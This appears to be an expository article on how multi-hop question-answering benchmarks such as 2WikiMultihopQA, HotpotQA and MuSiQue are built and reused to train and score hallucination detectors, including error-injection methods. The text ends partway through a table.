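# Multi-hop question-answering benchmarks such as 2WikiMultihopQA as training data for hallucination detectors

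## Multi-hop questions, hallucinations and detectors

A multi-hop question can be answered only by linking two or more separate facts. Natural language processing researchers built large datasets of such questions, including HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue, to test whether a machine can reason across several texts. Researchers have since also used these datasets to train hallucination detectors, which score a language model's output as hallucinated or not. Because the datasets record the correct answer, and in some cases the facts leading to it, researchers can identify wrong outputs with little effort.

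### One question and its parts

*Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (Ho, Nguyen et al., 2020), which introduced 2WikiMultihopQA, gives the example question "Who is the paternal grandfather of John Cecil, 7th Earl of Exeter?" The question comes with ten short Wikipedia passages, and answering it requires combining two of them. The passage on the 7th Earl lists his parents as John Cecil, 6th Earl of Exeter, and Elizabeth Brownlow. The passage on the 6th Earl states that he was the son of John Cecil, 5th Earl of Exeter.

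A hop is one step of reasoning that uses one fact to reach the next entity or the answer. Going from the 7th Earl to his father is one hop, and going from the father to the grandfather is another. The 6th Earl is the bridge entity, the unnamed intermediate who links the two facts. The 5th Earl is the gold answer, which the dataset records as correct, and the two passages that lead to him are the gold passages. The other eight are distractors, which resemble the gold passages but are not needed to answer the question. Ho and colleagues also mark the two sentences that identify the fathers, called the supporting facts, and write each hop as an evidence triple of subject, relation and object: (7th Earl, father, 6th Earl) and (6th Earl, father, 5th Earl). They generated the question from a database, using the rule that a father's father is a grandfather.

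Other authors use the word hop more loosely. Mavi, Jangra and Jatowt (2022), in *A Survey on Multi-hop Question Answering and Generation*, observe that a hop leads from one document to another in some work, and from one section of a long document to the next in other work. In their own account, a system reasons in several steps if it reaches at least one intermediate conclusion before the answer, and each intermediate conclusion is a necessary premise for the next. They call the whole sequence a reasoning chain. Because each step depends on the one before it, a system that gets the 7th Earl's father wrong will reach the right grandfather only by luck.

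### Three things called hallucination

The meaning of "hallucination" has changed over time. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the term to research on machine translation, where it referred to translations unrelated to the source text. Researchers on summarisation then applied it to any passage of a summary that the document did not support, even a true one. Once capable general-purpose models arrived, it came to mean, usually, fluent text that is false about the world. The same answer can be a hallucination under one meaning but not another. Suppose a model reads that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and, when a user asks where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. As Liu and colleagues note, a summarisation researcher might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while a researcher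 on general question answering might not, because it is true.

Recent papers still define hallucination differently. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) defines it as content that is inaccurate or that external evidence does not support. *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs* (2025), a thesis, uses the word only for conflicts with world knowledge. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) found that researchers apply it to factual errors, unfaithfulness to a source and faulty reasoning, often without defining it. They would restrict it to errors that a model states with confidence, so that "I don't know" never counts. Only 35% of the papers in their audit defined it that way, although 23 of the 24 first authors they surveyed agreed that hallucination should be distinguished from expressed uncertainty.

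Work on multi-hop questions needs separate names for three faults: a false statement, a statement that the supplied passages do not support, and an invalid reasoning step. Examples from the Cecil family can show each fault on its own.

Suppose a model gives the correct grandfather and adds that the 6th Earl was the 5th Earl's first son. The History of Parliament biography *CECIL, John (1674-1721)* confirms this addition, but the supporting sentence describes him only as "the son", so a checker confined to that evidence would have to mark the addition as unsupported. Conversely, if a passage wrongly stated that the 6th Earl was the son of the 4th, a model answering "the 4th Earl" would have reasoned validly from the passages, but its answer would be false.

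A reasoning step can be invalid even when every statement is true and the passages support the conclusion. For example, an argument about the 7th Earl might be that a grandfather is two generations back and seven minus two is five, so his grandfather is the 5th Earl. The conclusion is correct, but the inference is invalid because titles do not always pass from father to son. The 7th Earl's brother Brownlow succeeded him as the 8th Earl, so the same method would give Brownlow's father instead of his grandfather. A right answer reached in this way is a case of spurious correctness.

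Real errors are usually less clear-cut. In *Where Reasoning Diverges* (2026), Gao, Ding and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B three times on a question from 2WikiMultihopQA about the paternal grandfather of Arthur Gore, 2nd Earl of Arran. In all three runs, the model correctly identified his father, the 1st Earl, and the 1st Earl's father, Sir Arthur Gore, 2nd Baronet. In two of them, it then continued up the family tree and gave the 1st Baronet as the answer, two generations too far. One of these two reasoning chains consists of four statements about who was whose father, all true and all in the passages, followed by a bad deduction. A detector that checked only the stated facts would find no error before the last line. Sometimes the model gives no chain to check. In an example from *MA-RAG* (2025), Llama3-70B just names the 13th Earl of Oxford as the paternal grandfather of the 17th, but the gold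 answer is the 15th.

In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) formally distinguish support from truth. They use the dataset's short gold answer as the reference. Under the faithfulness rule, an output is hallucinated if it contains any claim that the reference does not entail. Under the factual correctness rule, it is hallucinated if it contains a claim that the reference contradicts, or a false specific claim, such as a wrong date or name. The two rules agree about a correct bare answer, a correct answer with a false detail attached, and a wrong answer. They disagree about a correct answer with a true detail that the reference lacks, as in the example of the first son. Neither rule would flag the argument from counting, because both examine claims and not the inferences between them.

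Datasets that record more than an answer are useful for labelling hallucinations. A labeller can use the gold answer to identify a wrong conclusion and the passages to check whether a claim is supported. To find the hop where a reasoning chain went wrong, the labeller needs something like the evidence triples in 2WikiMultihopQA.

### Kinds of detector

Detectors differ mainly in their input. Text classifiers take the output as text, usually together with the question and the passages, and return a score. A verifier is a text classifier that checks a reasoning step against the passages. Many of these systems use natural language inference, which means deciding whether one text entails another. According to *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of detection methods, inference models work particularly well on unfaithful output, whereas detecting false statements typically requires outside knowledge.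 A general language model given written instructions to do the same job is called an LLM judge.

A developer training a verifier from scratch needs many examples, each containing passages, a question, an output and a label. If the verifier is to judge individual steps, each step needs its own label. Inference models are already trained on general sentence pairs, and a judge needs no training set, but developers still need some labelled outputs to test how reliable they are.

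A probe is a small classifier trained on a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces for every token (a word or part of a word) as the model processes text. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026), a comparison of twenty-two detection methods, describes one well-known probe, SAPLMA, as a logistic classifier on the last layer's activations at the final token. It is trained on labelled outputs and the activations recorded for each, so a developer who changes the underlying model must record the activations again and refit the probe.

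A hallucination detector can probe a different model from the one that wrote the answer. In *FlashAttention with Statistics*, Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues (2026) gave small Qwen3 models (0.6 to 8 billion parameters) a context and another model's finished answer, then trained probes on the Qwen3 models' internal signals. Probing is therefore possible even when the generator is proprietary and its activations are unavailable.

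Other methods compare several sampled answers, on the assumption that a model tends to repeat an answer it has learned. SelfCheckGPT draws ten samples and measures how far they contradict one another. Semantic entropy groups the samples by meaning and computes H = −Σ p log p, where p is the share of samples in each group. If all ten samples name the 5th Earl, H is 0. If five name the 5th Earl and five name the 4th, H is log 2, or about 0.69, and the answer looks doubtful.

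Sampling methods can produce such scores without labels, though a user still needs labelled outputs to choose a cut-off and test the method. They take a lot of compute. Hussain and Kantarcioglu count ten additional passes through the model per prompt for SelfCheckGPT. They can also miss a mistake that the model repeats, because its answers look consistent. On the Arran question, two runs out of three agreed on the wrong man. Kim and colleagues use the term confabulation for confident errors that persist however the question is phrased, and found that existing detectors perform poorly on them.

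Every kind of detector needs someone to establish which outputs are wrong, at least for testing if not for training, and this is slow work. Valjakka and colleagues had one annotator label 900 answers (three models' answers to each of 300 questions) and a second annotator label 300 of them as well. The annotators could consult outside sources when the gold answer did not settle whether an answer was correct. Valjakka and colleagues describe their annotation budget as limited, and they collected only one verdict per answer.

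Labelling each hop is even harder. Ho and colleagues had three graduate students answer each of 100 questions and give the evidence triples. At least one of the three matched the recorded answer on 91 questions, but the full set of triples on only 64. Ho and colleagues suspect that the main reason is naming, since one person can appear under several names in Wikidata, the database behind the triples. Even so, the gap suggests that step-level labels need a lot of care.

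Training sets are much larger. Shan, Bauer and Manning (2025), who call human evaluation slow and expensive, trained their detector in *Osiris* on 39,876 examples, about 44 times the number that Valjakka and colleagues labelled by hand. They reached that size by having GPT-4o write the wrong answers.

### How researchers score detectors

Suppose a test set contains 100 answers, of which 20 are hallucinated, a base rate of 20%. A detector flags 25 answers, 15 of which are hallucinated. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are hallucinated, here 15/25 or 0.60. Recall is the share of hallucinated answers that the detector flags, here 15/20 or 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75), or about 0.67. A detector that flagged every answer would have perfect recall, but its precision would be 0.20 and its F1 only about 0.33.

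Precision depends on the base rate of hallucination. If the same detector is run on 100 hallucinated and 100 sound answers, with the same error rates as before, it will catch 75 of the hallucinated answers and wrongly flag 12 or 13 of the sound ones. Its precision rises to about 0.86, although the detector itself has not improved.

Exact match and a second version of F1 are metrics for grading answers to questions. Exact match is 1 if the answer is the same as the gold answer, apart from trivial differences such as punctuation, and 0 otherwise. This version of F1 measures word overlap with the gold answer, which can be misleading when answers are short and factual. For example, "John Cecil, 4th Earl of Exeter" shares five of its six words with the gold answer, for an F1 of 0.83, but is the wrong man. Turning F1 into a hallucination label requires choosing a threshold, and a lenient one would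 count this answer as correct.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, can be calculated without choosing a threshold for the detector. It is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen hallucinated item a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one. If two hallucinated answers score 0.9 and 0.4 and two sound ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the hallucinated answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. Unlike precision, AUROC does not depend on the base rate, which is why Hussain and Kantarcioglu prefer it for comparisons across datasets. However, it does not show how many false alarms a user would face at a particular threshold.

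Some researchers obtain labelled errors by error injection, writing deliberate mistakes into annotated answers or reasoning chains, as Shan and colleagues did with answers from MuSiQue. Others prefer sampled errors, which they collect by running a model on the questions and labelling its mistakes. Sceptics hold that detectors trained on either kind of error can learn features of the dataset rather than of the errors, and Hussain and Kantarcioglu attribute much of the field's reported progress to such dataset features.

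## How 2WikiMultihopQA, HotpotQA and MuSiQue were built and what they measure

The errors a researcher can label with a dataset depend on what was recorded when its questions were written. Ho and colleagues used a program to generate 2WikiMultihopQA's questions from a database of facts, so they could store the facts behind each question. Crowd workers wrote HotpotQA's questions about pairs of passages, and MuSiQue joins simple questions from older datasets into longer ones.

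### The four question types in 2WikiMultihopQA

2WikiMultihopQA contains 192,606 questions of four types. All of them come from triples in Wikidata, whose entries correspond to Wikipedia articles.

Compositional questions are the most common type, with 86,979 examples. Each one spells out two successive hops. For example, the program combines the triples (La La Land, distributor, Summit Entertainment) and (Summit Entertainment, founded by, Bernd Eichinger) into the question "Who is the founder of the company that distributed La La Land film?" A reader finds the distributor in the passage on the film, then the founder in the passage on the company.

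Inference questions also rest on two linked triples, but a logical rule merges their relations into one. The triples (Abraham Lincoln, mother, Nancy Hanks Lincoln) and (Nancy Hanks Lincoln, father, James Hanks) yield "Who is the maternal grandfather of Abraham Lincoln?", with James Hanks as the answer. The question about the 7th Earl of Exeter is of this type. *ConRAG* (2026), a paper on inferring multi-hop relations, points out that the wording gives no hint of the bridge entity. A reader has to work out that a maternal grandfather is a mother's father before looking for the mother. There are only 7,478 inference questions.

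The 57,989 comparison questions each compare two entities. For "Who was born first, Albert Einstein or Abraham Lincoln?", the triples give 14 March 1879 for Einstein and 12 February 1809 for Lincoln, so the answer is Lincoln. This type has no bridge entity, because the question names both men and a reader can look up the dates in either order. A model can also answer correctly from a wrong date. If it put Lincoln's birth ten years too late, it would still choose him.

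Each of the 40,160 bridge-comparison questions needs four triples. To answer "Which movie has the director born first, La La Land or Tenet?", a reader needs each film's director and each director's date of birth. Damien Chazelle, who directed La La Land, was born in 1985, and Christopher Nolan, who directed Tenet, was born in 1970, so the answer is Tenet.

Answers in 2WikiMultihopQA average about two words. "Yes" or "no" makes up 31.2% of them, dates 16.9%, films 13.5% and people 11.7%. Short answers are easy to grade, but they give a detector that sees only the answer little text to judge. A yes/no question also has only one possible wrong answer.

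### How the program built a question

Ho and colleagues started with templates, which are questions with blanks for the names. They took the 17,456 comparison questions in HotpotQA's training data, used software to replace names with labels such as "person", and wrote comparison templates by hand from the resulting patterns. They dropped templates for questions that a reader could answer from a single passage. They extended the comparison templates to make bridge-comparison ones, and wrote the compositional and inference templates themselves.

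For inference questions, they also needed rules about which relations combine. They started from the output of AMIE, a program that finds regularities in databases, and checked each rule by hand against the relations in Wikidata. This left 28 rules. For example, if b is a's spouse and c is b's mother, then c is a's mother-in-law.

To make a compositional or inference question, the program picks an entity e, follows one relation to a second entity e1, and follows another relation from e1 to the answer, e2. It takes the summary at the top of each Wikipedia article as the passage on that entity, and checks which names appear where:

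- The passage on e must mention e1, or a reader could not make the first hop.
- The passage on e1 must mention e2, because a system answers these questions by copying words from the passages.
- The passage on e must not mention e2, because a reader could then find the answer without the second passage.

In the Cecil example, the passage on the 7th Earl has to name the 6th Earl but not the 5th, and the passage on the 6th Earl has to name the 5th. One condition in the published paper also bars e2 (the 5th Earl) from the passage on e1 (the 6th), which contradicts the second requirement and is presumably a misprint. The checks test only for names, so a passage could pass by naming the 6th Earl without saying he was anyone's father. Wikipedia and Wikidata also do not always agree.

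For a comparison question, the program picks two entities of the same kind and looks for a relation that Wikidata records for both, such as date of birth. Each entity's passage must contain its value for that relation.

Two entities picked at random seldom share a nationality or birthplace, so the program at first produced far more "no" than "yes" answers. Ho and colleagues balanced the two. They also removed ambiguous questions, which have more than one correct answer. If a film has two directors, for example, a question about its director's birthplace may have two correct answers.

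The distractors in 2WikiMultihopQA were chosen from the 50 Wikipedia passages most similar to each question by tf-idf, which counts shared terms and gives rare ones more weight. They are about the same types of entity as the gold passages, so that a system cannot pick out the gold passages by type alone. Most questions come with two gold passages and eight distractors, but bridge-comparison questions have four gold passages and six distractors. The development and test sets each contain 12,576 questions that a single-hop solver failed to answer. The other 167,454 questions are for training.

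### Three tasks and a joint score

A system tested on the full benchmark has to give the answer, pick out the supporting facts and write the evidence triples. Each task has its own precision (P), recall (R) and F1. For the answer, these count shared words. For the other two tasks, they count correct sentences and correct triples. The joint score multiplies them for each question:

P(joint) = P(answer) × P(facts) × P(triples)

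R(joint) = R(answer) × R(facts) × R(triples)

Joint F1 = 2 × P(joint) × R(joint) / (P(joint) + R(joint))

Suppose a system names the right grandfather, marks the two correct sentences plus an irrelevant one, and gets one of the two triples right and the other wrong. Its joint precision is 1 × 2/3 × 1/2, or 1/3, and its joint recall is 1 × 1 × 1/2, or 1/2. The joint F1 is therefore 0.4, even though the answer is correct. The benchmark's score is the average over all questions.

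In 2020, Ho and colleagues tested a neural network adapted from HotpotQA's baseline, with an extra component to produce evidence triples. On 2WikiMultihopQA's test set, its F1 was about 44 for answers, 65 for supporting facts and 15 for triples, and its joint F1 was about 5. They also compared it with three graduate students on a sample of 100 questions. The widest gap was on triples, where the network's F1 was 16.7 and the students' was 78.8, counting the best of the three students' attempts at each question.

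That gap was mostly due to a weak baseline. In October 2021 the NA-Reviewer system reached an F1 of 70.8 on triples and a joint F1 of 65.2 on the dataset's leaderboard. Most later work reports only the answer score, so a recent result on 2WikiMultihopQA usually doesn't show whether the system could state the intermediate facts.

### HotpotQA: questions from crowd workers

In *HotpotQA*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) used Wikipedia's hyperlinks instead of a database because they wanted more varied questions than a fixed list of relations allows. If the opening paragraph of one article links to a second article, the subject of the second can often serve as a bridge entity. Some links are useless for this because the articles have little else in common, as with the thousands of articles that link to a country's page. Yang and colleagues therefore selected 591 categories of suitable pages by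 hand. They showed each crowd worker two linked passages and asked for a question that needed both. For comparison questions, they showed passages on two members of the same list, such as the world's highest mountains.

The worker also marked the sentences that determine the answer. One question is about the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died shortly before the release of the album *Apple*. The passage on Mother Love Bone shows that this was the singer Andrew Wood, and a passage on another album connects him with the band Malfunkshun. The dataset lists five supporting sentences for this question, but it does not record that Wood is the bridge entity or which hop each sentence belongs to.

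HotpotQA has 112,779 questions, including 18,089 mostly single-hop ones that Yang and colleagues kept for training. They read 100 questions from the development and test sets to see what reasoning each required. Forty-two required the reader to identify a bridge entity and then look up a fact about it. Another 27 were comparisons, and 15 asked for an entity that met several conditions at once. Six needed only one of the two passages, and two could not be answered from the passages. In a separate sample of 100 answers, 6% were "yes" or "no", a much smaller share than in 2WikiMultihopQA.

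In HotpotQA's distractor setting, a system receives the two gold passages and eight distractors. In the full-wiki setting, it must find the gold passages among the opening paragraphs of more than five million articles. The 2018 baseline had an answer F1 of 59.0 in the distractor setting and 34.4 in the full-wiki setting, so searching was a large part of the difficulty. Crowd workers scored 91.4 on a sample of 1,000 questions. The baseline's joint F1 in the distractor setting was 41.4, compared with about 5 on 2WikiMultihopQA. However, HotpotQA's joint score covers only answers and supporting facts, while 2WikiMultihopQA's also includes triples, so a poor result on triples lowers only the latter.

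### MuSiQue: single-hop questions joined together

A crowd worker can write a question that seems to need two hops but needs only one. *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from HotpotQA that asks which satirical novel the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect* is best known for. The author is Kurt Vonnegut, but a reader can answer without knowing this because the passages mention only one person known for a satirical novel.

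Trivedi and colleagues tried to prevent this by building questions from the bottom up. They collected single-hop questions from five existing datasets, each with its answer and a Wikipedia passage. They could join two questions if the answer to one was a named entity that appears in the other. "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" has three steps: Giles died in Belfast, Belfast is in Northern Ireland, and Northern Ireland uses the pound sterling.

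The MuSiQue researchers then tested whether the second question in each pair could be answered without the first answer. They hid the first answer wherever the second question mentioned it, trained models to answer the second question anyway, and discarded the pair if the models did well. Only 26.5% of the candidate second questions survived this filter. The researchers also discarded first questions that models could answer without reading any passage. They combined the remaining pairs into chains and branching structures of two to four hops, in six shapes, and 17 crowd workers turned these into natural questions.

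MuSiQue has 24,814 questions, of which 16,899 have two hops, 5,910 have three and 2,005 have four. Each comes with 20 passages. The distractors are gold passages from the pool of single-hop questions, so a system cannot recognise a gold passage by its general style. Trivedi and colleagues also split the data so that no training question shares a sub-question, an intermediate answer or a gold passage with any development or test question. Neither HotpotQA nor 2WikiMultihopQA separates its splits this strictly.

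For every question, MuSiQue records the sub-questions it breaks down into, the answer to each, and the passage that contains that answer. It does not mark individual sentences, as *Single Sequence Prediction over Reasoning Graphs for Multi-hop QA* (2023) notes.

A larger version of the dataset pairs each question with an unanswerable twin that has the same wording. To make each twin, Trivedi and colleagues picked one of the sub-questions at random and made sure that none of the 20 passages contained its answer. A system has to answer the original and recognise that the passages do not support an answer to the twin, and it scores zero on the pair if it misjudges either one. The twins are useful for labelling hallucinations in the sense of unsupported output, because any answer to a twin goes beyond the passages, even if it is a true fact the model learned in training.

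Trivedi and colleagues also compared the three datasets using the same crowd workers and training sets of equal size. The workers' answer F1 was 84.5 on HotpotQA, 83.2 on 2WikiMultihopQA and 78.0 on MuSiQue. The best model at the time scored 79.8 on 2WikiMultihopQA, less than four points below the workers, but only 49.8 on MuSiQue, about 28 points below them.

### What a score measures and where models stand

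In the usual setting, the supplied passages contain everything needed to answer the question. A high score therefore means that a system can pick out relevant facts from ten or twenty short passages and connect them. It does not show that the system could have found the passages itself, or that it knows the facts without them. An answer score also does not show which facts the system used. Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found in *REALHOP* that current models often still answer correctly without the evidence for one hop.

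By 2026, models had caught up with the crowd workers on much of this. For *SAFE*, a paper on checking reasoning steps with a verifier, Kwon, Yoon and Hwang (2026) first tested two commercial models without the verifier on 100 questions from each dataset. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 94 correctly on 2WikiMultihopQA, 90 on HotpotQA and 71 on MuSiQue. GPT-5.4 mini answered 85, 93 and 82 correctly, in the same order. These samples exclude questions for which Kwon and colleagues could not reconstruct a supported chain, so they may be slightly easier than the full datasets. On larger samples, Tao and colleagues found average accuracies of 88.6% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 81.2% for Gemini 3.6 Flash and 87.4% for Qwen 3.7 Max.

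The newest figures, from October 2026, are in a paper by a company that sells a document-search system. In *Toryx Stratum*, Sánchez, Dehnad and Siero (2026) gave five models 300 questions from each dataset. They added more distractors, bringing the total to about 35 passages per question on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA and 45 on MuSiQue. Each cell in the table gives exact match, then F1.

| Model | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
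|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82.7 / 90.0 | 68.7 / 82.6 | 67.0 / 77.4 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 83.3 / 90.6 | 69.7 / 81.9 | 66.7 / 78.6 |
| Grok 4.6 | 82.0 / 90.8 | 64.0 / 79.1 | 62.3 / 78.0 |
| GPT-6.1 | 74.0 / 81.5 | 62.3 / 78.9 | 59.3 / 75.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78.3 / 85.0 | 63.3 / 80.1 | 58.0 / 74.5 |

On 2WikiMultihopQA, four of the five models score above the crowd workers' F1 of 83.2, and on MuSiQue the best models roughly match the workers' 78.0. The workers read fewer passages than the models and answered different questions, so small differences in F1 are weak evidence that either group is better.

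GPT-6.1's score of 74.0 and GPT-5.4 mini's 85 out of 100 are not directly comparable. Sánchez and colleagues supplied more passages and required an exact match, while Kwon and colleagues had an LLM judge whether the answer meant the same as the gold answer. The grading method can affect a score more than the choice of model. In Kwon and colleagues' main experiment, the small model Qwen3-8B, without a verifier, had an exact match of 53.7% on 2WikiMultihopQA, but the judge accepted 85.6% of its answers. Treating every failed exact match as a hallucination would contradict the judge on nearly a third of all the model's answers.

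High accuracy also makes natural errors scarce. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite makes six mistakes per 100 questions, so collecting 1,000 wrong answers from it takes nearly 17,000 questions. Llama 3.1 8B, which got 67.5% right in the same paper, would produce that many from about 3,100 questions, though its mistakes may not resemble those of a stronger model.

The mistakes are also unevenly spread across question types. *Beyond Retrieval Failure* (2026) reports results for an older model, GPT-4o-mini, on 1,000 questions from 2WikiMultihopQA. According to an LLM judge, the model correctly answered 88.1% of comparison questions, 85.6% of bridge-comparison questions, 66.7% of compositional questions and 48.1% of inference questions. Compositional and inference questions made up about half of the set but produced three quarters of the errors. Some of these errors came from the search system that supplied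 the passages, but a detector trained on such errors could still score fairly well by recognising only the type of question.

A few researchers still test the intermediate steps. In *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Liu, Fu and Wu (2026) gave models the questions and passages from MuSiQue and asked them to break each question into sub-questions, with answers and supporting passages. They counted how many of MuSiQue's recorded steps had a close match in the model's version. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered 96.0% of the steps and GPT-5 recovered 93.4%, compared with 68.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Claude Sonnet 4.5's share fell from 97.3% on two-hop questions to 91.7% on four-hop ones. Strong models can therefore usually reproduce the steps needed to answer a question, although a correct plan can still contain a wrong intermediate answer.

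### From annotations to error labels

A labeller can use the triples in 2WikiMultihopQA or the decompositions in MuSiQue to identify the hop where an error occurs. For HotpotQA, the labeller would first have to reconstruct the hops from the marked sentences.

Records of individual hops also allow finer labels than right and wrong. *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026) labels each of the 6,404 hops in MuSiQue's development set by whether the passages a search system retrieved for that hop contained the needed fact. The passages lacked the fact for 50.9% of hops. A text classifier trained to predict this label reached an F1 of 0.785.

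Such records describe one route to the answer, but there may be others. If the passages mentioned the 7th Earl's paternal uncle and the uncle's father, a model could reach the 5th Earl through them. A labeller who accepted only the recorded triples would mark this valid chain as an error.

| | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of questions | Crowd workers | Templates and Wikidata triples | Single-hop questions, joined and reworded |
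| Number of questions | 112,779 | 192,606 | 24,814 |
| Gold passages | 2 of 10 | 2 or 4 of 10 | 2 to 4 of 20 |
| Supporting sentences | Yes | Yes | No |
| Record of each hop | None | Evidence triple | Sub-question, answer and passage |
| Unanswerable versions | No | No | One for each question |
| Error labels possible | Wrong final answer; claim without support in the marked sentences | The same, plus the wrong entity or relation at a given hop | Wrong final answer; wrong intermediate answer; any answer to an unanswerable question |

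## The case for writing errors into annotated reasoning

Anyone who labels a finished reasoning chain has to find the mistake first. With error injection, the researcher starts from a valid chain, replaces one step with a wrong one and records the change. For example, 2WikiMultihopQA lists the 5th Earl of Exeter as the father of the 6th. If a researcher changes "5th" to "4th", the location and type of the error are already known, and nobody has to read the chain to label it.

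The main reason to write errors into annotated reasoning is that it costs less than having people label each step. Li, Luo and Du (2024), in *FG-PRM*, applied the same idea to mathematics because human labels for individual steps are expensive and existing collections of them are small. They sampled 700 training and 100 test problems, with worked solutions, from each of two benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH. Llama-3-70B then wrote errors into the solutions to produce 12,000 examples per benchmark, and no human had to label the new steps.

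Injecting errors also lets the researcher produce as many of each kind as the detector needs. Strong models make few mistakes on 2WikiMultihopQA, and any particular kind must be rarer still. Real mistakes also cluster on certain types of question. With injection, the same question can appear once with a valid step and once with a corrupted one, so the type of question gives no clue to the label.

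The guarantee holds only if the replacement is wrong. This is easy to ensure when a relation has a single correct value. For example, a person has one biological father, so any other man's name is an error. But a band can work with several orchestras, so swapping one for another produces a wrong answer only if the band never worked with the replacement.

### Wrong answers to MuSiQue questions

The simplest way to inject an error is to change only the final answer. Osiris (Shan et al.) defines a hallucination as a claim that the supplied text does not support, and builds its training data from MuSiQue in two stages.

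For the sound examples, Shan and colleagues gave GPT-4o a question, the evidence and MuSiQue's answer, and told it the answer was correct. GPT-4o then had to explain why, citing the evidence. They call this verification, but GPT-4o was justifying a verdict it had been given. The sound labels are therefore only as reliable as MuSiQue's answers.

For the hallucinated examples, Shan and colleagues told GPT-4o to write an answer that differed subtly from the gold one and that the evidence did not support. The new answer could appear in the evidence, as long as it did not answer the question. GPT-4o also had to describe what it had changed. Shan and colleagues report no separate check that the new answers were wrong.

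The resulting set has 39,876 examples, and 49.5% of them are hallucinated. The passages in each example average about 2,200 tokens and the explanation about 45. Shan and colleagues fine-tuned four Qwen2.5 models on the set. The largest, with 7 billion parameters, became the Osiris detector.

One example uses the question "Who did the band of the song Creeping Death collaborate with?" In the evidence, the band is Metallica, which collaborated with the San Francisco Symphony, the gold answer. Another band, the Scorpions, collaborated with the Berlin Philharmonic, which GPT-4o gave as the hallucinated answer. Because the Berlin Philharmonic is also an orchestra and appears in the passages, a detector has to work out which orchestra goes with which band to reject it.

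GPT-4o's explanation of this example is slightly wrong. It describes the San Francisco Symphony as the orchestra Metallica worked with "for 'Creeping Death'", but the passage connects the orchestra with *S&M*, not that song. The label is still right, but a detector trained to produce explanations as well as verdicts would also learn from the muddled explanation.

Shan and colleagues chose multi-hop questions because they expected these to teach a detector to check how facts connect. In a single-hop dataset, they argue, a model can often copy the answer from one sentence or rely on words that often occur together. MuSiQue's questions require several hops, and its distractors contain plausible wrong answers. They also cite an experiment in which convincing but misleading passages reduced language models' F1 on multi-hop questions by up to 45%. If such passages mislead the models that write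 answers, a detector needs to be trained on them.

This is a good reason to expect multi-hop data to help, but Shan and colleagues did not test it directly. They compared their detectors with the same Qwen2.5 models before fine-tuning, not with detectors fine-tuned on single-hop questions. Their improvement on a separate benchmark therefore shows that the training helped, but not that the extra hops were the reason. They also praise MuSiQue's unanswerable questions but do not explain whether or how they used them in the training set.

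An answer-level label also doesn't identify which reasoning step failed. A model could reach "Berlin Philharmonic" through an error in the second hop, by correctly identifying Metallica as the band behind "Creeping Death" but naming the wrong orchestra. It could also make the error in the first hop, by mistaking the Scorpions for the band and then correctly naming the orchestra they worked with. The label is the same in both cases. To tell them apart, a researcher has to inject errors into the steps.

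### Errors in individual steps

In SAFE, Kwon and colleagues trained a verifier on reasoning errors in this narrower sense. They allowed three kinds of step. An attribution step states one fact from one passage and corresponds to a single triple. A logical step makes one comparison, calculation or inference from earlier steps. A final answer step gives only the answer.

They had gpt-oss-120b, a large open-weight model, build the training examples as follows:

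1. It extracted triples from the gold passages and merged different names for the same person or thing.
2. It looked for a set of triples that led to the gold answer. Kwon and colleagues dropped questions for which it found none.
3. It wrote a plan for answering the question. For MuSiQue, it converted the dataset's recorded sub-questions into steps.
4. It carried out the plan using only the gold passages, citing a passage for each fact. This gave a valid chain.
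5. It received the valid chain, one step to corrupt and the definition of one type of error, and wrote a replacement for that step in the same format.

Kwon and colleagues report about 3,900 valid chains and 7,600 corrupted ones. The training set contains 11,515 labelled examples from 5,060 questions, and 5,476 of the examples come from 2WikiMultihopQA. They count among the 11,515 examples 848 hard cases that they added later, based on the verifier's own failures. The two rounded figures probably include these cases too, since they add up to 11,500.

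There are ten types of error in four categories:

- **Procedural:** the step does not help to answer the question. It may be off-topic, repeat an earlier step, announce a plan without doing anything, or carry on after the chain has reached the answer.
- **Attribution:** the step misuses the passages. It may contradict them, add something they do not contain, or report that a fact is missing when it is there. It may also give a fact about someone before establishing what that person has to do with the question.
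- **Logical:** the conclusion does not follow from the earlier steps.
- **Final answer:** the answer does not match what the chain concluded.

A step can have several faults at once, so Kwon and colleagues fixed the order of the checks. The verifier checks final answer steps separately, for consistency with the chain. For any other step, it first checks whether the step is useful, then whether it is true or valid, and stops at the first fault. A step that is both irrelevant and false therefore counts as off-topic.

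Not every step can contain every type of error. Li and colleagues point out that a step that is only arithmetic leaves little room for a factual mistake. Before injecting errors, they had a language model decide which steps could plausibly contain each of their six error types. Kwon and colleagues' scheme has a similar restriction built in, because attribution errors belong to attribution steps and fallacies to logical ones.

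### Four ways to corrupt the Cecil chain

The triples for the question about the 7th Earl of Exeter's paternal grandfather give this valid chain:

1. According to the passage on the 7th Earl, his father was the 6th Earl. (Attribution)
2. According to the passage on the 6th Earl, his father was the 5th Earl. (Attribution)
3. A father's father is a paternal grandfather, so the 5th Earl is the 7th Earl's paternal grandfather. (Logical)
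4. Answer: John Cecil, 5th Earl of Exeter. (Final answer)

The table shows one possible error from each category. Each replaces a single step and leaves the steps before it unchanged.

| Category and type | Replacement | Why it is an error |
|---|---|---|
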